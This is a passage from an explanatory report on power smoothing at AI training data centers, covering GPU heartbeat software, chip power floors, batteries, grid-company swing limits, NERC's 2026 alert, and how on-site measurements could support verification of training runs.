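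Oracle has since used a similar approach on its own training clusters, described in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*. Instead of relying on slow power readings, the software keeps sending each chip a tiny task and measures how long it takes. If the task finishes quickly, the chip is idle and the second program can start work; that program stops when the task slows down, which means training is using the chip. The system responds in about 5 milliseconds. Oracle reports that it reduced power fluctuations with little loss of speed, but gives no percentage.

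#### Chip settings

The second method is built into newer chips. On NVIDIA's GB200, an operator can set how fast power may rise and fall, a floor that power should not drop below during a job, and how long the chip stays at that floor after work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested a floor of 65% of rated power on real chips, using a program that produces a square wave. They then simulated a 90% floor using the power readings from the training job. The higher floor increased energy use by 10.5%.

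The highest floor available was 90% of rated power, and the chips could briefly exceed rated power by at least 10%, so their power could still vary by at least 20% of the rating. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, these settings alone could not meet the limit.

Oracle, which was presenting its own alternative, estimates that this feature lasts one to two years, depending on use, and considers it impractical in the long term. Choukse and colleagues, who include NVIDIA employees, call the expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a chip, but say that experience with real training jobs will show more clearly how long it lasts.

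#### Batteries and supercapacitors

The third method stores energy while the chips communicate and releases it while they compute. Unlike the other two, it does not waste power on unneeded work. Choukse and colleagues favor storage in each server rack. *EasyRider* describes such a system, which stretches millisecond power changes over 30 seconds or more.

The training cycle requires little storage. To hold the example cluster at a constant 150 MW, batteries would have to supply 50 MW for 1.25 seconds in each iteration, or about 17 kilowatt-hours. Stopping the job requires far more storage. If the cluster's power fell from 200 MW to zero and the batteries spread that drop evenly over 30 seconds, they would have to absorb about 830 kilowatt-hours. Choukse and colleagues therefore suggest combining storage with chip settings or software, which can handle the start and end of a job.

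*Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes using a battery to smooth slow changes in a data center's power draw and a supercapacitor to smooth fast ones. The control system is designed to reduce swings at the frequencies of the grid's natural modes, where a distant observer would have the best chance of detecting them.

### What smoothing does to the signal

The table applies these methods to the example cluster, which without them switches between 200 and 100 MW every 2.5 seconds. It assumes the power floor applies to the whole site and the storage works like a 30-second moving average. The last column starts from a 1 MW oscillation on a distant line, which takes 10 minutes to detect with the illustrative noise used earlier.

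| Smoothing | Fundamental at the site | Record needed on the distant line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 MW | 10 minutes |
| 65% floor | 45 MW | 20 minutes |
| 90% floor | 13 MW | 4 hours |
| Storage over 30 seconds | at most 1.7 MW | about 10 days or more |

It can take much less smoothing to hide a cluster from measurements on a distant line than from an instrument at the site. With the same noise at the point of interconnection, an analyst could detect a 1.7 MW wave there in about three and a half minutes. A cluster with a 90% floor would still swing by 20 MW from peak to peak, which is more than the swing at the data center that Dominion traced.

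An inspector can still detect the pulsing on the feeders inside a site if the batteries are at its main connection. Batteries in the racks remove the pulsing from those feeders too, so the inspector would need a meter between the battery and the chips.

As smoothing becomes common, a steady line will remain useful evidence of training, but its absence will be weaker evidence against it. Suppose smoothing cut the share of training sites that show a line from 60% to 20% in the earlier example. Finding a line would then raise the probability of training from 30% to 46%, instead of 72%, and finding no line would lower it to 28%, instead of 16%.

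Smoothing also makes estimates based on total energy less accurate. Added computation and power floors use electricity without advancing the training, so an analyst who converts all of a site's energy into training computation will overestimate how much computation the run used.

### Limits on repetitive swings

Some grid companies now limit how much a large customer's demand may swing. The strictness of these limits varies enormously:

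| Grid company | Limit on rapid swings | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American Transmission Company (ATC), upper Midwest | less than 25 MW within 5 seconds | applies to new loads of 200 MW or more |
| Long Island Power Authority | 3.5 MW | proposed |
| Alberta Electric System Operator | 16 kW in 0.1 seconds and 160 kW in total | draft in February 2026 |
| ERCOT, Texas | no ramp limit specified | as of February 2026 |

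ATC's limit on oscillations is in its *Load Interconnection Guide* (2025). Customers can seek an exception if studies support it, according to ESIG's *Large Loads Requirement Philosophy* (2025). The limit was still among the criteria in ATC's *Large Load Interconnection Criteria Confirmation Form* (2026), last revised in June. Customers use the form to show how they will comply or explain why they will not.

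Rashwan and Meridji describe a second ATC rule, which requires any change of more than 50 MW to be slower than 0.5 MW per second. The example cluster would need at least 200 seconds to fall from 200 to 100 MW, so it could not do so in every iteration. Chip settings alone might not be enough to comply, because if 20% of a 200 MW job's power could still vary, the remaining swing would be 40 MW, above the 25 MW limit.

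The 10 to 15 MW swing at Dominion would have been within ATC's limit, even if the limit had applied to a site of that size. But it was three to four times the Long Island limit and 60 to 90 times Alberta's. A site can therefore follow one company's rules and still produce a traceable oscillation that another company's rules would nearly eliminate.

A square wave that just met ATC's limit would have a fundamental of about 16 MW, which would be easy to detect at the site. At Alberta's limit, the fundamental would be at most about 0.1 MW, and detecting it with the illustrative noise would take about 16 hours of perfectly regular pulsing.

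European grid companies also have rules against these swings. Fingrid in Finland prohibits large loads from causing cyclic power fluctuations. Fingrid, like TenneT in Germany, also requires batteries, other compensating devices or suitable controls where a load could force or amplify an inter-area oscillation. Rashwan and Meridji recommend that grid companies prohibit forced oscillations altogether. If a company accepts some, they advise setting limits at the frequencies that could excite natural modes or nearby generators.

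A limit on load swings at particular frequencies could make a cluster harder to detect from far away without reducing the size of its swing. Suppose a developer shortened each iteration from 2.5 to 1.67 seconds, which moves the swing from 0.4 to 0.6 Hz, to avoid a grid mode at 0.4 Hz with 5% damping. By the simple resonance formula, the grid's amplification would fall from 10 to about 0.8. The signal far from the site could shrink more than tenfold, while an instrument at the connection would still record the full swing.

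### NERC's Level 3 alert

NERC's alert of May 4, 2026 addressed the same problem across North America. NERC issued it after large customers suddenly reduced their demand and oscillations developed within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. The alert covers existing and new computational loads, including those that share a site with power plants. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, the alert lists AI training and electric arc furnaces among the loads most likely to force oscillations.

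The alert sets out seven essential actions for grid companies, covering subjects such as better models, system studies, tests before a site starts operating, and communication between operators and customers. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* also lists high-resolution fault recording, which matters most for tracing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), published before the alert, says planners would have to study the stability of areas with computational loads at least once a year.

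Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the seven actions are not mandatory in the way that reliability standards are, although NERC's July update says companies "must implement" them. Companies face no penalty for not carrying them out, but they did have to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer 33 questions by August 3. The answers can show NERC which companies monitor their large customers, but the alert does not guarantee a recorder at every data center.

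The separate registration proposal would bring data centers themselves under NERC's oversight. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that it would cover organizations that use or host at least 1 MW of computing, at sites with a total load of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts or more. Comments were due on May 15, 2026. Registration would give NERC a list of known sites to check, but it would not reveal a site whose owner failed to register.

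### Better records at the site

The rules that reduce the swing often require better measurements as well. Rashwan and Meridji compared what grid companies ask of large customers:

| Grid company | Measurements | Storage or access |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | PMU, fault recorder and event recorder at sites of 75 MW or more | set out in its operating guide |
| ATC | voltage, current, frequency and power for the whole site; no sampling rate specified | customer keeps 90 days of data |
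| Alberta Electric System Operator | PMU, with both continuous and triggered recordings | some PMU data streamed |
| Fingrid | at least 50 readings per second, rising to 4,000 during disturbances | data readily accessible |

Rashwan and Meridji recommend at least 100 readings per second and at least 20 days of storage. That rate is ample for the slow cycle of training and can show oscillations up to nearly 50 Hz. They also recommend instruments that can stream data as it arrives. Existing rules for solar and wind plants, which they use as a model, require owners to store recordings and make them retrievable, but not to stream them.

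Twenty days of data is little for checking a training run, which can last for months. Dominion's engineers needed about a year of data to find their site's three frequencies, and the first pattern alone would have nearly filled a 90-day record. An inspector who wanted to know whether one job had replaced another would have to copy the data regularly or require longer storage.

Some operators may create useful records for their own protection. Choukse and colleagues propose that data centers continuously monitor the spectrum of their power use and slow the computers if a dangerous frequency appears. This system would serve as a backup in case smoothing did not work as intended, and it would disconnect equipment if necessary. An inspector could use its log to see which frequencies appeared and when the operator responded.

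These rules therefore make remote searches harder but checks at known sites easier. A utility that once depended on a strong oscillation reaching its existing PMUs could instead record a weaker one at its source, though not at an undeclared site without a recorder.

### Who may see the data

The monitoring rules that Rashwan and Meridji describe exist to protect the grid, and none requires anyone to send the data to an AI regulator. Streamed measurements go to the grid company. Under ATC's rule, the customer keeps the recordings, so an inspector would depend on the customer under inspection to preserve them. An AI agreement would need its own terms for access, including who owns the instruments, how long the data must be kept and who may examine it.

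Developers would have reason to object to wide access to the measurements, because the timing of the pulses can show when a run starts, stops or fails. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They recommend limiting it to large-scale computing, vetting the sensors carefully and using technology that protects confidential data. For grid measurements, the utility could protect confidential data by giving the inspector only the frequency, size and duration of each oscillation and keeping the full recording in case of a dispute.
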